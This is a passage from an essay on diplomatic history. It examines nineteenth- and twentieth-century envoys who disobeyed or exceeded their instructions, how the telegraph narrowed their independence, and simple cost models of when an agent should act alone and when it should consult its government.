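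They came closer to disobedience over fishing. Monroe had told them not to let American rights to the fisheries be discussed, but a majority of the five proposed an article confirming both the Americans' liberty to fish in British waters and, in return, Britain's right to navigate the Mississippi. In an 1815 letter to Monroe, published in *A Letter of Jonathan Russell* (1822), Russell said he had opposed the offer. He thought it inconsistent with the instructions as the majority interpreted them, though his own interpretation was narrower. The dispute had little effect on the peace, because the final treaty left out both subjects.

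At Ghent, the British envoys were only a few days from London and could easily consult their government, while the Americans could not easily consult theirs. The British began by demanding a fixed boundary for the lands of their Indian allies, a subject on which the Americans had no instructions. The British asked whether the Americans would sign a provisional article, subject to ratification. When the Americans would not commit themselves, the British suspended the talks and sent a messenger to London that evening.

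The foreign secretary, Castlereagh, happened to pass through Ghent soon afterwards. *The Peace Negotiations at Ghent in 1814* describes how he thought his envoys were too forceful, told them to wait for new orders and advised the prime minister to give way a little. London could thus correct its envoys within days, but this close control meant they could hardly discuss their own proposals. In December, when the Americans asked what a British article was for, two of the envoys answered that it had come from England and that they were not there to explain their government's motives.

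Albert Gallatin, one of the Americans, complained at the same meeting that his side was at a great disadvantage because it constantly had to take responsibility itself, while the British referred "every detail" to London. John Quincy Adams records this in *Discussion of Peace (1814-15)*, an extract from his memoirs.

The distant envoys don't seem to have done worse. Britain dropped its demand for an Indian boundary and most of its other demands, and the treaty of 24 December largely restored the prewar position. But the British were also weary of war taxes and had lost a battle on Lake Champlain in September, so the result is weak evidence of which arrangement produces better negotiators.

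Under the treaty, the fighting would end only after both governments had ratified it. On 8 January 1815, while the text was still at sea, British troops attacked New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. The treaty reached Washington in mid-February, and the Senate approved it within days.

### Two envoys who agreed with each other, 1841

In 1839 Chinese officials at Canton confiscated and destroyed a large quantity of opium belonging to British merchants, and Britain sent a fleet. The foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, wanted payment for the opium, for debts Chinese merchants owed and for the expedition. He told his envoys to hold Chusan, an island the fleet would seize near the mouth of the Yangzi, until China paid.

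Charles Elliot, the British envoy, had spent years at Canton and wanted to end the fighting quickly and restart trade. On 20 January 1841 he announced that he had reached terms with Qishan, the Chinese emperor's commissioner. Under the Convention of Chuenpi, China would give Britain Hong Kong, pay it $6 million in instalments, conduct official relations with it on an equal footing and reopen trade at Canton. Elliot agreed to give back Chusan at once. British sailors raised their flag on Hong Kong six days later, before either principal had heard of the agreement.

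Both principals rejected it. The emperor, who had not authorised Qishan to give up territory, had him arrested, confiscated his property and had him brought to Beijing in chains. A court there sentenced Qishan to death, but the emperor later spared him. Palmerston heard about the convention in April. He accused Elliot of treating his instructions as waste paper, dismissed Hong Kong as a barren island and replaced him with Sir Henry Pottinger, who reached China in August, more than six months after the convention.

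The war lasted another year. In the Treaty of Nanking of August 1842, Britain obtained $21 million, five open ports and Hong Kong Island, which had been part of Elliot's bargain. Palmerston's refusal therefore benefited Britain, but it led to thousands of Chinese deaths. Elliot had wanted to avoid that kind of war, and anyone who counts both sides' losses will probably think better of his bargain than Palmerston did.

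Elliot and Qishan also illustrate a danger of leaving two envoys to negotiate unsupervised. Both would face the immediate consequences if the talks failed, and both had come to want an agreement more than their principals did. They found terms that each could accept, but both governments rejected them.

### Trist ignores his recall, 1847 to 1848

Nicholas Trist disobeyed the clearest order of any of these envoys. In April 1847 President James K. Polk sent him to join the American army in Mexico and make peace, with authority to offer up to $30 million for territory that included New Mexico and Upper California. Polk changed his mind in October because he thought keeping an envoy with the army made the United States look too eager, and because he had begun to want more land than he had first sought.

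The recall left Washington on 6 October and reached Trist on 16 November. He at first meant to obey, but by 4 December he had decided to stay and make a treaty if he could, telling his wife it was "the very last chance". A moderate Mexican government was ready to negotiate but might soon fall, and he feared that the United States would then face a long guerrilla war with nobody able to make peace. The order was by then two months old, and Polk had written it without knowing any of this.

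Trist signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo on 2 February 1848. It gave the United States the land in his original instructions for $15 million, half the highest sum Polk had authorised. The Mexican negotiators knew Trist had been recalled and signed anyway. Since he no longer had authority to sign, they were relying entirely on Polk to accept the treaty afterwards.

The treaty reached Washington on 19 February. Polk was furious with Trist, but he sent the treaty to the Senate because he had once approved its terms, the war was increasingly unpopular and an election was coming. The Senate approved it in March by 38 votes to 14. Trist left Mexico City under armed escort. Polk stopped his pay from the date of the recall, and Congress did not settle the debt until 1871.

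### Were the disobedient envoys right?

Jacobs attributes American envoys' disobedience to the kind of people the United States sent abroad. Americans distrusted professional diplomacy, and Congress paid so little for it that envoys usually needed their own money. Many took a post late in life, for a single task, after succeeding in another career. These men had little to fear from dismissal and tended to think they owed their loyalty to the country rather than the president. European diplomats, by contrast, depended on their governments for promotion. One nineteenth-century British commissioner called himself and his colleagues "little more than pens in the hands of the government at home".

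The historian Bradford Perkins gave a simpler explanation, that envoys had to decide for themselves because dispatches could take eight weeks to cross the Atlantic. Jacobs quotes Perkins but objects that European diplomats in the United States faced the same delay and disobeyed far less. He adds that American diplomats kept disobeying after the telegraph and telephone arrived.

These are fair objections, and the talks of 1782 support him, since the envoys ignored an adviser who was nearby. Still, delay and independence probably worked together. An envoy may want to disobey because he trusts his own judgment or has little to lose, and a slow post gives him time to finish before anyone can stop him. Trist doesn't fit the account of rich amateurs, because he needed his salary and knew he was ruining his career.

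The comparison with other countries is also weaker than Jacobs suggests. He asked fellow historians about diplomats from more than thirty countries, and in his reply to the reviewers he names five foreign diplomats who disobeyed, including Erskine. He omits Elliot, whom Palmerston dismissed for ignoring instructions, and Rutherford Alcock, who acted ahead of London's orders in Japan in 1864. Brian Etheridge, another SHAFR reviewer, wants a dataset that includes diplomats who followed their instructions. Without one, nobody can say how common disobedience was, or whether it was more common among Americans.

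A more serious problem with the claim that the Americans were nearly always right is how the cases were chosen. Chervinsky points out that Jacobs, by his own account in the introduction, chose case studies in which disobedience helped the country. The only exception is Joseph Kennedy, the ambassador in London who favoured appeasing Nazi Germany. The high success rate among these cases therefore can't show that disobedience usually works.

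Jacobs's introduction includes less flattering examples. President Andrew Jackson dismissed Anthony Butler, his minister to Mexico, in 1834, but Butler stayed for two more years and, without authority, kept trying and failing to buy Texas. Polk sent Elijah Hise to make commercial treaties with Guatemala and El Salvador, but Hise instead signed a treaty with Nicaragua for a canal route. The next administration never submitted it to the Senate.

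Ratification also makes disobedience look wiser. Suppose ten envoys break their instructions by guesswork. Five bring home treaties that would leave the principal 20 units better off than no treaty, and five bring home treaties that would leave it 20 units worse off. If every signature bound the principal, the gains and losses would cancel out. A principal that can refuse to ratify keeps the five good treaties and gains 100 units, minus any harm from the delay and lost trust that the five refusals cause. Every unauthorised treaty that takes effect is then a success, even though the envoys did no better than chance. Congress, Jefferson and Polk could all decline to proceed with a treaty, and the ones they accepted are the ones that became famous.

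Even a success for the principal may be a disaster for someone else. Under Trist's treaty, Mexico lost about 55 percent of its territory, by Statler's figure. Chervinsky adds that the new land revived the American quarrel over slavery and helped bring on the Civil War. Jacobs acknowledges that all of his cases had drawbacks, and that the peace with Britain threatened many Native Americans.

Jacobs's argument doesn't depend entirely on counting successes, however. In each of the three famous American cases, the envoys knew something important that their principal did not: that Britain would concede the land to the Mississippi, that Napoleon would sell everything, or that a Mexican government willing to sign might not last. They could not have used that knowledge if they had obeyed their instructions. Jacobs also describes an American ambassador in Laos in the 1950s who, in Jacobs's view, did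 lasting harm by following his orders closely.

Erskine also thought he had that kind of knowledge. He was right that the Americans would not accept Canning's terms, but he wrongly believed that Canning would settle for less. A principal who reads an envoy's explanation weeks later can see whether the bargain is good, but the envoy has to decide before he knows whether his government will accept it, as Monroe's did, or reject it, as Erskine's did.

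## How the telegraph narrowed instructions, 1850 to 1917

In March 1867 the United States agreed to buy Alaska from Russia. Unlike Livingston and Monroe in 1803, Edouard de Stoeckl, the Russian minister in Washington, could consult his government before he signed. On 25 March he telegraphed the main terms to St Petersburg, including a price of $7 million, and said he could sign if he had a reply within six days. The Russian government approved, provided the Americans added $200,000 to cover claims by the Russian-American Company. Secretary of State William Seward accepted, and he and Stoeckl finished the treaty at four in the morning on 30 March.

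European foreign ministries began using the telegraph in the early 1850s. In *Under the Wire*, the main history of the telegraph's effect on diplomacy, Nickles (2003) argues that it helped centralise foreign ministries and sped up disputes between governments.

The network spread unevenly. In 1857 a report from Lucknow of the uprising in India took 40 days to reach Trieste, the nearest telegraph station with a line to London, according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*. The first Atlantic cable opened in 1858 and failed after about a month. According to American Heritage's *Time Machine*, Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to the American president took sixteen and a half hours to send, still faster than a letter by ship, which took at least two weeks.

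Within Europe, the telegraph could already allow a reply by the next day. In 1864 a member of Parliament asked how the British envoy in Copenhagen could have answered, on 1 December, a despatch that London had written on 30 November. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister replied that no Foreign Office messenger could travel that fast. London had used the telegraph. By 1898 Washington could reach American ships at Haiti in as little as twelve minutes, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay*.

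### Why envoys began to ask

Suppose the duke who is selling his port raises a point that the envoy's instructions don't cover. The envoy has a 20% chance of guessing wrongly what the ruler wants, and the ruler would lose 10 from a wrong guess, so she loses 2 on average if the envoy guesses. A letter home and the reply take six weeks. If there is a 30% chance that another buyer takes the port in that time, and the ruler expected to gain 15 from it, she loses 4.5 on average if the envoy asks, so the envoy should guess.

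A telegram brings the answer in a day or so. If it costs 0.5 to send and a day's delay costs almost nothing, he should ask. He is as good at guessing as he was before, and the ruler trusts him as much as she did, but she now makes the decision herself. (If the telegram costs 3, he should go back to guessing.)

The ruler can also write narrower instructions. Without a telegraph, Madison had to rank the possible outcomes of the Louisiana talks in advance. A foreign minister with a telegraph line can order one step, wait for the counterpart's reply and then order the next. He needs frequent reports to do this, because each order depends on how the last step went. Steury (2004), in a review of *Under the Wire*, writes that governments sent instructions more often and demanded more reports, and that the centre of diplomacy shifted from embassies to foreign ministries.

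The telegraph also made more work, because staff had to encode and decode each message. Steury describes diplomacy turning from a career that left time for other pursuits into a more than full-time job. In 1859 the Foreign Office hired resident clerks to deal with telegrams that arrived after hours.

The telegraph also took away an envoy's best excuse for acting alone. Trist could say that his recall was out of date, but an envoy who could get an answer by the next day couldn't say that about his orders. If he settled a doubtful point without asking, his government would expect him to explain why.

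Viscount Stratford de Redcliffe, a former British ambassador in Constantinople, told a parliamentary committee in May 1861 that a government was likely to word a telegram more peremptorily than a despatch (*Minutes of Evidence*). An envoy who departed from a telegram therefore took on more responsibility, "however necessary" the departure was, and a junior envoy might not dare. Stratford also warned that telegrams could carry mistaken information or premature instructions. A minister at home who replies within a day may do so before the envoy has found out what is going on.

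But telegrams left the envoy freer to choose his words. A member of the committee suggested that despatches used to give an ambassador the exact words to use with a foreign government, whereas a telegram left the wording to his tact, and Stratford agreed. That March, according to Hansard, the foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, had told the Commons that the need for fuller communications was "even greater now than it ever was before".

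Historians disagree about how much independence envoys lost. Steury thinks the new constraints may have been more annoying than real, because most governments still hesitated to ignore a senior ambassador. Nickles himself found that the telegraph did not always deprive diplomats of their autonomy, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Under the Wire*.

### A cable at $5.25 a word

Stoeckl's telegram about Alaska cost nearly $10,000. That was cheap for a $7.2 million sale, but very few diplomatic questions were worth that much.

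Seward had learned about the prices a few months earlier. France had put an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, on the throne of Mexico and kept troops there to support him. In November 1866 Seward heard that Napoleon III was delaying the first stage of their withdrawal, and he wrote a stern protest for John Bigelow, the American minister in Paris. The historian Ralph Weber describes what followed in *Seward's Other Folly*.

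Seward needed a code because American and foreign telegraph operators would handle the message. Bigelow had already warned him that the French interior ministry saw everything sent over a French wire. The State Department's code dated from 1803 and replaced words and parts of words with numbers. It turned Seward's 780 words into 1,237 groups of figures and 88 symbols. The telegraph company's rules required the clerk to spell out the numbers in letters as well, which brought the total to 3,722 words.

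The cable cost $19,540.50, or $5.25 a word. The company charged double for code, and an uncoded message that Seward had sent earlier in the month cost half as much per word. At the uncoded rate, his 780 words in plain English would have cost about $2,050, so encoding them made the cable more than nine times as expensive. The department's cables for November came to almost $25,000, the president's annual salary.

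The message wasn't especially fast or accurate either. Seward's department handed it in on the evening of 23 November. It began to arrive in Paris early on 26 November, and the last part came the following afternoon. It contained more than thirty-five errors, many of them made when spelling out the numbers. For example, the clerk sent 1424 as "fourteen twenty six".

Seward refused to pay. In the spring of 1867 he told his ministers in Paris and London to stop using the cable, and the telegraph company eventually sued the government. He also ordered a cheaper code, which used one letter for each of the most common words and two or three letters for most others. European and American telegraphers often ran the letters together, so the department sometimes could not read a message until a copy came by post weeks later. One message from Vienna was never decoded. The department kept this code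 until 1876.

Telegraph prices fell over the next half-century, but they still affected what diplomats sent. On 13 July 1914 Frank Mallett, the American vice-consul general in Budapest, wrote to Washington to warn of war. His superiors had told him to be frugal, so he sent a letter rather than a telegram. According to Steury, it arrived on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

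An enemy could also intercept and decode a telegram. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, cabled an offer of alliance for Mexico. British codebreakers read it on the way, and its publication in March helped bring the United States into the First World War.

### The Trent affair and time to cool

On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a United States warship under Captain Charles Wilkes stopped the *Trent*, a British mail ship, and took off two envoys whom the Confederacy was sending to Europe. The North celebrated Wilkes. The British government protested and demanded redress, and for several weeks war seemed likely.

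No Atlantic cable was working. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Trent Affair* reports that the news reached Britain by ship on 25 November, 17 days after the seizure, and the London papers two days later. It calls the delay critical to avoiding a war. Britain's demands then had to cross by ship too, and in late December Lincoln's government agreed to release the two men.

The argument for delay is that anger fades before governments can exchange letters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Trent Affair*, public fervour on both sides had cooled by the time Britain had heard of the seizure, sent its demands and received a reply. Nickles, who devotes a chapter to the affair, argues more broadly that faster disputes led statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed governments towards war in fast-moving crises. Steury adds that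 before the telegraph, the public generally formed its opinion long after a crisis was over.

But delay was only one of the things that kept the peace in 1861. The Council on Foreign Relations also credits Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, who softened the British demands before they left London. It gives most weight to both governments realising how damaging a war would be. Albert could still have softened the demands if there had been a working cable, though he would have had less time before the public wanted an answer.

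The slow post did some harm too. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, heard about the seizure only in late November, according to the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Trent Affair*. Wilkes had acted without orders, but Adams had no instructions that would have let him tell the British so. Americans had weeks to praise Wilkes before they knew how seriously Britain took the matter, which made it more embarrassing to give the prisoners back. Slow news had probably done far more harm in 1812. Delay probably helps if the main danger is that angry people will act too soon, but it does harm if a prompt message would have cleared up what they are angry about.

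The war of 1870 between France and Prussia better illustrates the danger of speed. Spain had secretly offered its vacant throne to Leopold, a relative of the Prussian king. The Spanish delegate telegraphed Madrid that he would be back with the answer by 26 June, while parliament was still sitting. According to TheArticle, a cipher clerk wrote 9 July by mistake, so the members went home. The delegate returned to an empty building and had to explain why he wanted the members recalled. Paris heard about the offer on 3 July.

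Leopold's father withdrew his candidacy on 12 July. The French government then told its ambassador to demand a promise that Leopold would never be a candidate again. King Wilhelm, who was at the spa town of Ems, refused and telegraphed an account of the meeting to his chief minister, Otto von Bismarck. Bismarck asked the generals whether the army was ready, then shortened the text so that it read like a snub. He released it, and France went to war within days.

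TheArticle suggests that under the older procedure Bismarck would have travelled to Ems, seen the king and drafted a more careful reply. Perhaps he would have, but he chose the wording after checking that the army was ready, and he could have shortened a letter in the same way. The telegraph gave him a chance to publish the snub while the French were still angry about the candidacy.

### Vienna's three weeks

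The crisis of July 1914 is the usual example of diplomats overwhelmed by messages. *Diplomacy by WhatsApp* quotes the historian Stephen Kern, who wrote that diplomats "could not cope with the volume and speed of electronic communication". In 1917 the British diplomat Ernest Satow complained that the telegraph and telephone left no time for reflection.

The dates don't fit this explanation very well. An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the Austrian heir, on 28 June, and Austria did not deliver its ultimatum to Serbia until 23 July. Steury concludes from this gap of more than three weeks that speed was not the issue. The Austrian government had about as much time as a letter would have taken to cross the Atlantic in 1861, and it used part of that time to secure German support. It was no calmer at the end of July than at the beginning, which suggests that time alone is not enough to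 calm a government.

Steury thinks hesitation in London did more harm. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, so feared a catastrophic war that Britain hung back, which in Steury's view helped bring the war about. A faster telegraph line could not have made Britain's position clearer while Grey was unsure of it.

Kern's account is more convincing for the days after 23 July, when governments across Europe were exchanging threats and proposals at the same time. But much of the hurry came from deadlines the governments themselves set, such as the 48 hours Austria-Hungary gave Serbia to answer. The telegraph let Serbia consult Russia within that time, which it could not have done by courier.

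### The man at the end of the wire

Lord Palmerston is supposed to have greeted his first diplomatic telegram with "By God, this is the end of diplomacy!", a remark that Spokojny (2023), in a review of *Delegated Diplomacy*, dates to the 1860s. He had replaced Elliot for disobedience, so he might have been expected to welcome tighter control over envoys.

Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Vienna, deplored the "telegraphic demoralisation" of diplomats who had once had to act for themselves and were now "content to be at the end of the wire". Edmund Hammond, the senior official at the Foreign Office from 1854 to 1873, complained that the telegraph put everyone in a hurry and tempted officials "to answer off-hand points which had much better be considered". If both were right, envoys were leaving decisions to officials who did not take the time to consider them.

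Both men had a stake in the older way of working, but there was a good case for control from the capital. Lohof (1997), in *The Berlin Embassy of James Watson Gerard*, describes how, for much of the nineteenth century, American missionaries, ambitious officers and inept consuls created situations abroad, and Washington responded late and badly. In Lohof's view, the transoceanic telegraph made it easier for the State Department to form and coordinate policy and see that its envoys carried it out. A foreign minister also receives reports from every court and knows what the government has promised elsewhere, while an envoy sees only one court closely. A telegraph line would also have let Erskine find out in a day or two that Canning was serious about his three conditions.

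According to some historians, as messages became faster, governments came to value diplomats partly for slowing things down. A minister who can send an order within the hour might send a foolish one. If the order has to go through an embassy, someone who knows the country reads it first and can ask whether the minister really means it. A retired British diplomat defended this role in 1922, when heads of government had taken to settling matters in hurried conferences. *Old Diplomacy Defended*, a newspaper report of his views, describes the envoy as a "buffer" between the people who make the final decision.

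Bigelow had acted as a buffer of this kind in 1866. Seward expected him to read the $19,540 cable to Napoleon III. Bigelow thought Seward had written it more for Congress than for the French, and he believed the French were already anxious to bring their troops home. He kept the text to himself and asked the French government why it had put off the first departures. A minister told him on 30 November that the transport ships were waiting at Vera Cruz and that the whole force should be back in France by March. The last French troops sailed from Vera Cruz on 11 March 1867.

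## A test case: British ministers in Japan before and after the cable, 1859 to 1902

Diplomats blamed the telegraph for their loss of independence, but other changes in the same period may have contributed. Railways and steamships also sped up letters, as Steury points out, and a government that becomes more interested in a country will probably watch its envoy there more closely, whatever the technology. One way to separate these causes is to follow a single post from before the telegraph to long after it arrived. Nicholls (2009), in *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*, does this for the British ministers in Japan.

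At first, instructions from London took two to three months to reach Edo (now Tokyo). The telegraph network reached Japan in 1870–71, and a message could then arrive within hours. The ministers' general orders changed much less. They were to uphold Britain's treaty rights and encourage trade, without war if possible.

### Alcock acts first and explains afterwards

Rutherford Alcock, who had spent fifteen years as a consul in China, arrived in Japan in 1859 with a rank below minister plenipotentiary. He believed that the Japanese took rank seriously and that his American counterpart outranked him. Within two months he promoted himself to plenipotentiary, which let him negotiate directly with the ministers of the shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan in the emperor's name. He wrote home on 10 August to explain and offered to resign if the government objected. The foreign secretary,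 Lord John Russell, confirmed the new rank on 8 December. By then the Japanese had been dealing with Alcock as a plenipotentiary for four months, so Russell could hardly have refused.

That same week Alcock warned the Japanese that peace between the two countries might depend on the result of a meeting with him. Russell replied in February that he wished Alcock had not threatened war, because if Japan ignored the threat, Britain would either look weak by doing nothing or have to fight over a commercial treaty. The objection was sound, but it reached Alcock too late to affect what he said.

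In the summer of 1863, gun batteries belonging to the feudal domain of Chōshū attacked three foreign vessels in the Shimonoseki Strait, according to *Great Britain, the Great Powers, and the Shimonoseki Incident* (Kodet, 2021). The strait stayed closed to most foreign trade, and in 1864 Alcock organised a joint attack with the French, Dutch and American envoys. That August the shogun's envoys came back from Paris with a convention, just agreed with the French government, that promised to reopen the strait within three months. The four Western envoys, including the French one, didn't believe the shogun could do it, and they pressed his government into refusing ratification.

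Meanwhile, Russell's orders and Alcock's reports crossed at sea.

| Date in 1864 | In London | In Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Orders limit naval action to defending British lives and property | |
| 8 August | Russell recalls Alcock to explain the situation | |
| 28–29 August | | The allied fleet sails |
| 5–8 September | | The fleet destroys the batteries, and Chōshū asks for peace |
| 28 September | | Alcock reports the victory |
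| 19 November | | Alcock, who now has the recall, writes a defence |
| 27 November | Russell receives the report of 28 September | |
| 2 December | Russell approves the attack | |

The British admiral's report was just as slow. He dated it 15 September, and it reached the Admiralty on 16 November, according to The London Gazette. With a working cable, the July orders would have arrived a month before the fleet sailed, and Alcock would have had to call off the attack or openly disobey.

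In his defence, Alcock wrote that ministers 14,000 miles away could be forgiven for misjudging events, but that their representative in Japan could not. He would rather risk censure than fail by following instructions "dictated in ignorance of the actual circumstances". He left Japan before Russell's approval arrived, was praised when he got home, and was promoted to the legation in Beijing.

Russell's change of mind is weak evidence that Alcock had judged well, because Russell approved the attack once he knew that it had succeeded with little loss to the allies. He might have found the same explanation less persuasive after a defeat. The only effective check on Alcock came from the admiral in Japan. Alcock also wanted the fleet to attack Hagi, the supposed stronghold of Chōshū's lord, but the admiral decided that his task was finished once the strait was open.

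### Parkes asks for a harbour

Alcock's successor, Harry Parkes, was at least as ready to use force. As acting consul at Canton in the 1850s, he had helped turn a dispute over a ship, the *Arrow*, into the Second Opium War, and the fighting began before London knew about it. He served in Japan from 1865 to 1883, about five years without a cable and more than ten with one.

The cable made little difference to his daily work. Telegrams to London were expensive, and he did most of his business in handwritten despatches. But in July 1875 he became convinced that Russia and Japan were planning to attack Korea and that a German warship was looking for a base there. On 20 July he telegraphed the foreign secretary, Lord Derby, in cipher. He urged that the navy occupy Port Hamilton, a Korean harbour in the strait between Korea and Japan, within the week, and said that the local admiral supported him.

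Derby noted on a copy of the telegram that he could not conceive why anyone had proposed the scheme. The Foreign Office telegraphed the British representatives in Berlin and St Petersburg, who had heard no rumour of an attack, and told Parkes to drop the plan. By 4 August, about two weeks after Parkes's telegram, London had checked his story in two other capitals. Parkes could not easily have done that from Tokyo, and in 1864 a letter from Japan would still have been at sea after two weeks.

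Nicholls thinks Parkes would very likely have seized the harbour if he had been unable to ask, and Parkes's record at Canton supports this. But he kept a low profile during Japan's civil war of 1868–69, when no cable could have restrained him. In 1875 the cable alone didn't restrain him either, since he had to decide to ask and then wait past his own deadline. He wanted the navy to act within a week, and Derby's note is dated 30 July, ten days after the telegram.

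Gordon Daniels, who wrote a study of Parkes, believed that the telegraph destroyed Parkes's independence. Nicholls considers this an exaggeration, because he found only one case, Port Hamilton, in which London used the cable to overrule Parkes. Otherwise, Parkes went on making decisions much as he had before.

### Satow asks for directions

Ernest Satow had worked as an interpreter for both Alcock and Parkes. When he returned to Tokyo as minister in 1895, he spoke fluent Japanese and had many friends among the country's leaders. He said on the day he arrived that the diplomat's field had "greatly diminished" since Parkes's time. He now used the telegraph routinely, and he persuaded the Japanese government to run a line to his lakeside cottage.

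Two weeks later Satow wrote to Lord Salisbury, who was both prime minister and foreign secretary, and asked for directions on what line to take. In a reply dated seven weeks after the request, Salisbury told him to concentrate on trade and doubted that Japan would make a useful ally. In May 1896 Satow warned that Japan would come to terms with Russia if Britain didn't support it, but Salisbury did not take up the subject.

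Satow sent Salisbury 78 semi-official letters in five years and received very few instructions of any kind, because Salisbury had decided not to have much of a policy on Japan. In September 1896 Salisbury's private secretary wrote to reassure Satow that people in London valued his letters even though Salisbury didn't answer them, and explained that the government had chosen to "lie low" in the Far East. Salisbury had nothing against the telegraph, and in 1889 he had said that the Foreign Office existed by virtue of it.

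Satow still had less freedom than Alcock, however, because the lack of instructions left him free mainly in small matters. He wrote more about politics than trade, although his orders emphasized trade, and nobody stopped him. But he couldn't offer Japan an alliance when he knew that Salisbury didn't want one.

In *A Guide to Diplomatic Practice*, which he wrote some twenty years later, Satow advised an envoy with unsuitable instructions to telegraph for new ones and explain his reasons in full, since it was "better to spend money on telegrams than to risk the failure of a negotiation". The advice works only if someone at home answers, and Satow knew from experience that they might not.

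### The alliance of 1902

By 1900 London had more reason to answer. Japan had defeated China in 1895, Russia was expanding in East Asia, and the Foreign Office had set up a Far Eastern department in 1899. Satow exchanged posts with Sir Claude MacDonald, the minister in Beijing. Within months, the government called MacDonald back to London to ask what he thought of an alliance with Japan.

Lord Lansdowne, who had become foreign secretary in 1900, negotiated the treaty in London during 1901 with the Japanese envoy there, Hayashi Tadasu, according to History Today's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Alliance*. MacDonald gave his opinion, but once he was back in Tokyo, his main job was to pass drafts between the two governments. Britain and Japan signed the treaty on 30 January 1902. Nicholls dates the end of the independent British minister in Japan to these talks, about thirty years after the cable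 arrived.

Salisbury, still prime minister, had doubts about the treaty to the end. The treaty, published by JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records, required each ally to stay neutral if the other went to war with one power, but to join the war if a second power attacked its ally. Japan could therefore start a quarrel with Russia, and Britain would have to fight if France took Russia's side. The Spectator, a British weekly, warned of this danger in February 1902 and noted that the allies had promised only to communicate, not to obtain each other's consent.

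Supporters of the alliance argued that it would let Britain react quickly in a crisis. Salisbury answered in a memorandum of 7 January 1902 that an emergency "so sudden that the telegraph will not be able to cope" was not very probable, and that the risk of one certainly didn't justify letting another power decide whether Britain went to war. If Japan could ask for help by telegraph when a crisis came, Britain could wait until then to decide.

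This is a good argument against giving up a decision merely to save time. But Japan also wanted a promise because Britain might refuse when the telegram came, however quickly it arrived, and an ally that is free to refuse does less to deter an enemy.

### Why control came thirty years late

Historians disagree about how much the telegraph reduced envoys' independence. Nicholls contrasts Nickles with Daniel Headrick. By Nicholls's account, Nickles found that the telegraph eventually devastated the independence of officials abroad. Headrick argued in *The Invisible Weapon* that control on the edges of empires did not tighten dramatically, because telegrams were expensive and often garbled and many officials there were too independent. The two may disagree less than Nicholls suggests, since Publishers Weekly credits Nickles with a milder conclusion.

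Nickles and Headrick also studied different places. Nickles built his book around the War of 1812, the *Trent* affair and the Zimmermann telegram, disputes that the governments concerned could not ignore. Headrick wrote about distant territories that ministers at home seldom had time to think about. Japan was that kind of place for Britain at first but later became a prospective ally, and the cable was in use for most of the period.

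Cost and garbling explain a good deal about the 1870s. The Foreign Office's three deciphered copies of the Port Hamilton telegram all have mistakes and missing words. But these obstacles shrank. Headrick (2010) reports in *A Double-Edged Sword* that a telegram between London and Bombay took about six hours after the direct cable opened in 1870 and usually one or two hours by the end of the century. The price of a telegram from Japan fell from 11 francs a word in 1875 to 7.70 in 1897. If cost had been the main obstacle, Satow should have received noticeably more direction than Parkes, but he didn't.

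The foreign secretary's time is a better explanation. Suppose an envoy guesses wrongly one time in five, and the time the foreign secretary needs to study a question properly is worth 5 units. If a wrong guess about a port regulation would do Britain 1 unit of harm, answering prevents only 0.2 units on average, so he should leave the question to the envoy. If a wrong guess about seizing a harbour would do 500 units of harm, answering prevents 100 on average, so he should answer. A cheaper telegram doesn't change this much, because most of what he gives up by answering is time. But if Japan becomes so important that an ordinary mistake does more than 25 units of harm, he should start answering ordinary questions too.

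This fits the order of events in Japan, where London used the cable to veto a dramatic act long before using it to direct everyday policy. The calculation assumes that London would give the right answer, which was doubtful at first. When Parkes appeared before a House of Commons committee in 1872, its members asked him very basic questions about the region. The Foreign Office had to learn more about Japan before it could direct a minister there sensibly.

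Routine business followed a similar pattern in the colony of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. *Communicating Empire* (Fletcher, 2012) compares the telegrams and letters sent between its governor and London. A letter took about a month each way and a telegram about four hours, yet officials still sent more letters than telegrams and often repeated in a letter what they had telegraphed. Fletcher concludes that telegraphy played only a minor role in the colony's administration. A colonial governor is not an envoy, but he too had a distant superior who was responsible for many other places.

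Evidence from many more places also suggests that the telegraph restrained dramatic acts. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of great powers' conquests and annexations since 1816, identifies who made the decision in 251 cases. In 55 of them, or 22 percent, people on the spot acted without authority from the capital. Such cases were more common where the territory had no telegraph station, but they continued after the cables arrived. Nine of the twenty British cases date from after 1870, and Japanese officers conquered Manchuria without authority as late as 1932. The count covers only successful expansion, so it leaves out Port Hamilton and every other plan that a capital stopped in time.

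A comparison of three men at one post can settle only part of the argument. Satow's five years show that a working cable does not by itself produce close control, but not how much of the later change came from Japan's importance, because other things changed too. Nicholls does not study the three ministers who served between Parkes and Satow, so some of the shift may have happened earlier than he thinks. Trull (2023), in *A 'New Diplomatic History' of Anglo-Japanese Relations*, argues that Parliament, the press, the navy and hundreds of minor officials also shaped British policy. A comparison of three senior men tends to miss those influences.

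The comparison between the last two ministers, Satow and MacDonald, is also uneven. Satow was handling ordinary business, whereas MacDonald was minister when Britain and Japan negotiated a military alliance, which a cabinet would want to control under almost any conditions. The foreign secretary had also changed, from Salisbury to Lansdowne. Lansdowne might have answered more of Satow's letters in 1896, and Salisbury might have left MacDonald alone if he had still been running the Foreign Office in 1901.

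## Why governments still delegate when they can call at any moment, 1947 to 2026

On 27 June 1947 the foreign ministers of the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Paris to discuss an American offer of aid to Europe, which became the Marshall Plan. Jacobs reports that the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, refused to answer even "the most innocuous questions" until he had telephoned Moscow.

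*Instructions to the Soviet Delegation at the Meeting of Foreign Secretaries* (1947) contains eleven points. The delegation was to find out what kind of credit the Americans were offering, ask for the minutes of earlier British and French talks, and object to foreign inspectors in countries that took American aid. It could make a few concessions, such as inviting former enemy countries for consultation only.

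No such list can cover every question a counterpart might ask. When a question fell outside his list, Molotov could guess or call, and under Stalin a wrong guess was dangerous even for a foreign minister. Jacobs considers this an extreme case and adds that Molotov sometimes showed more independence. In early July, on Stalin's instructions, Molotov turned down the American offer.

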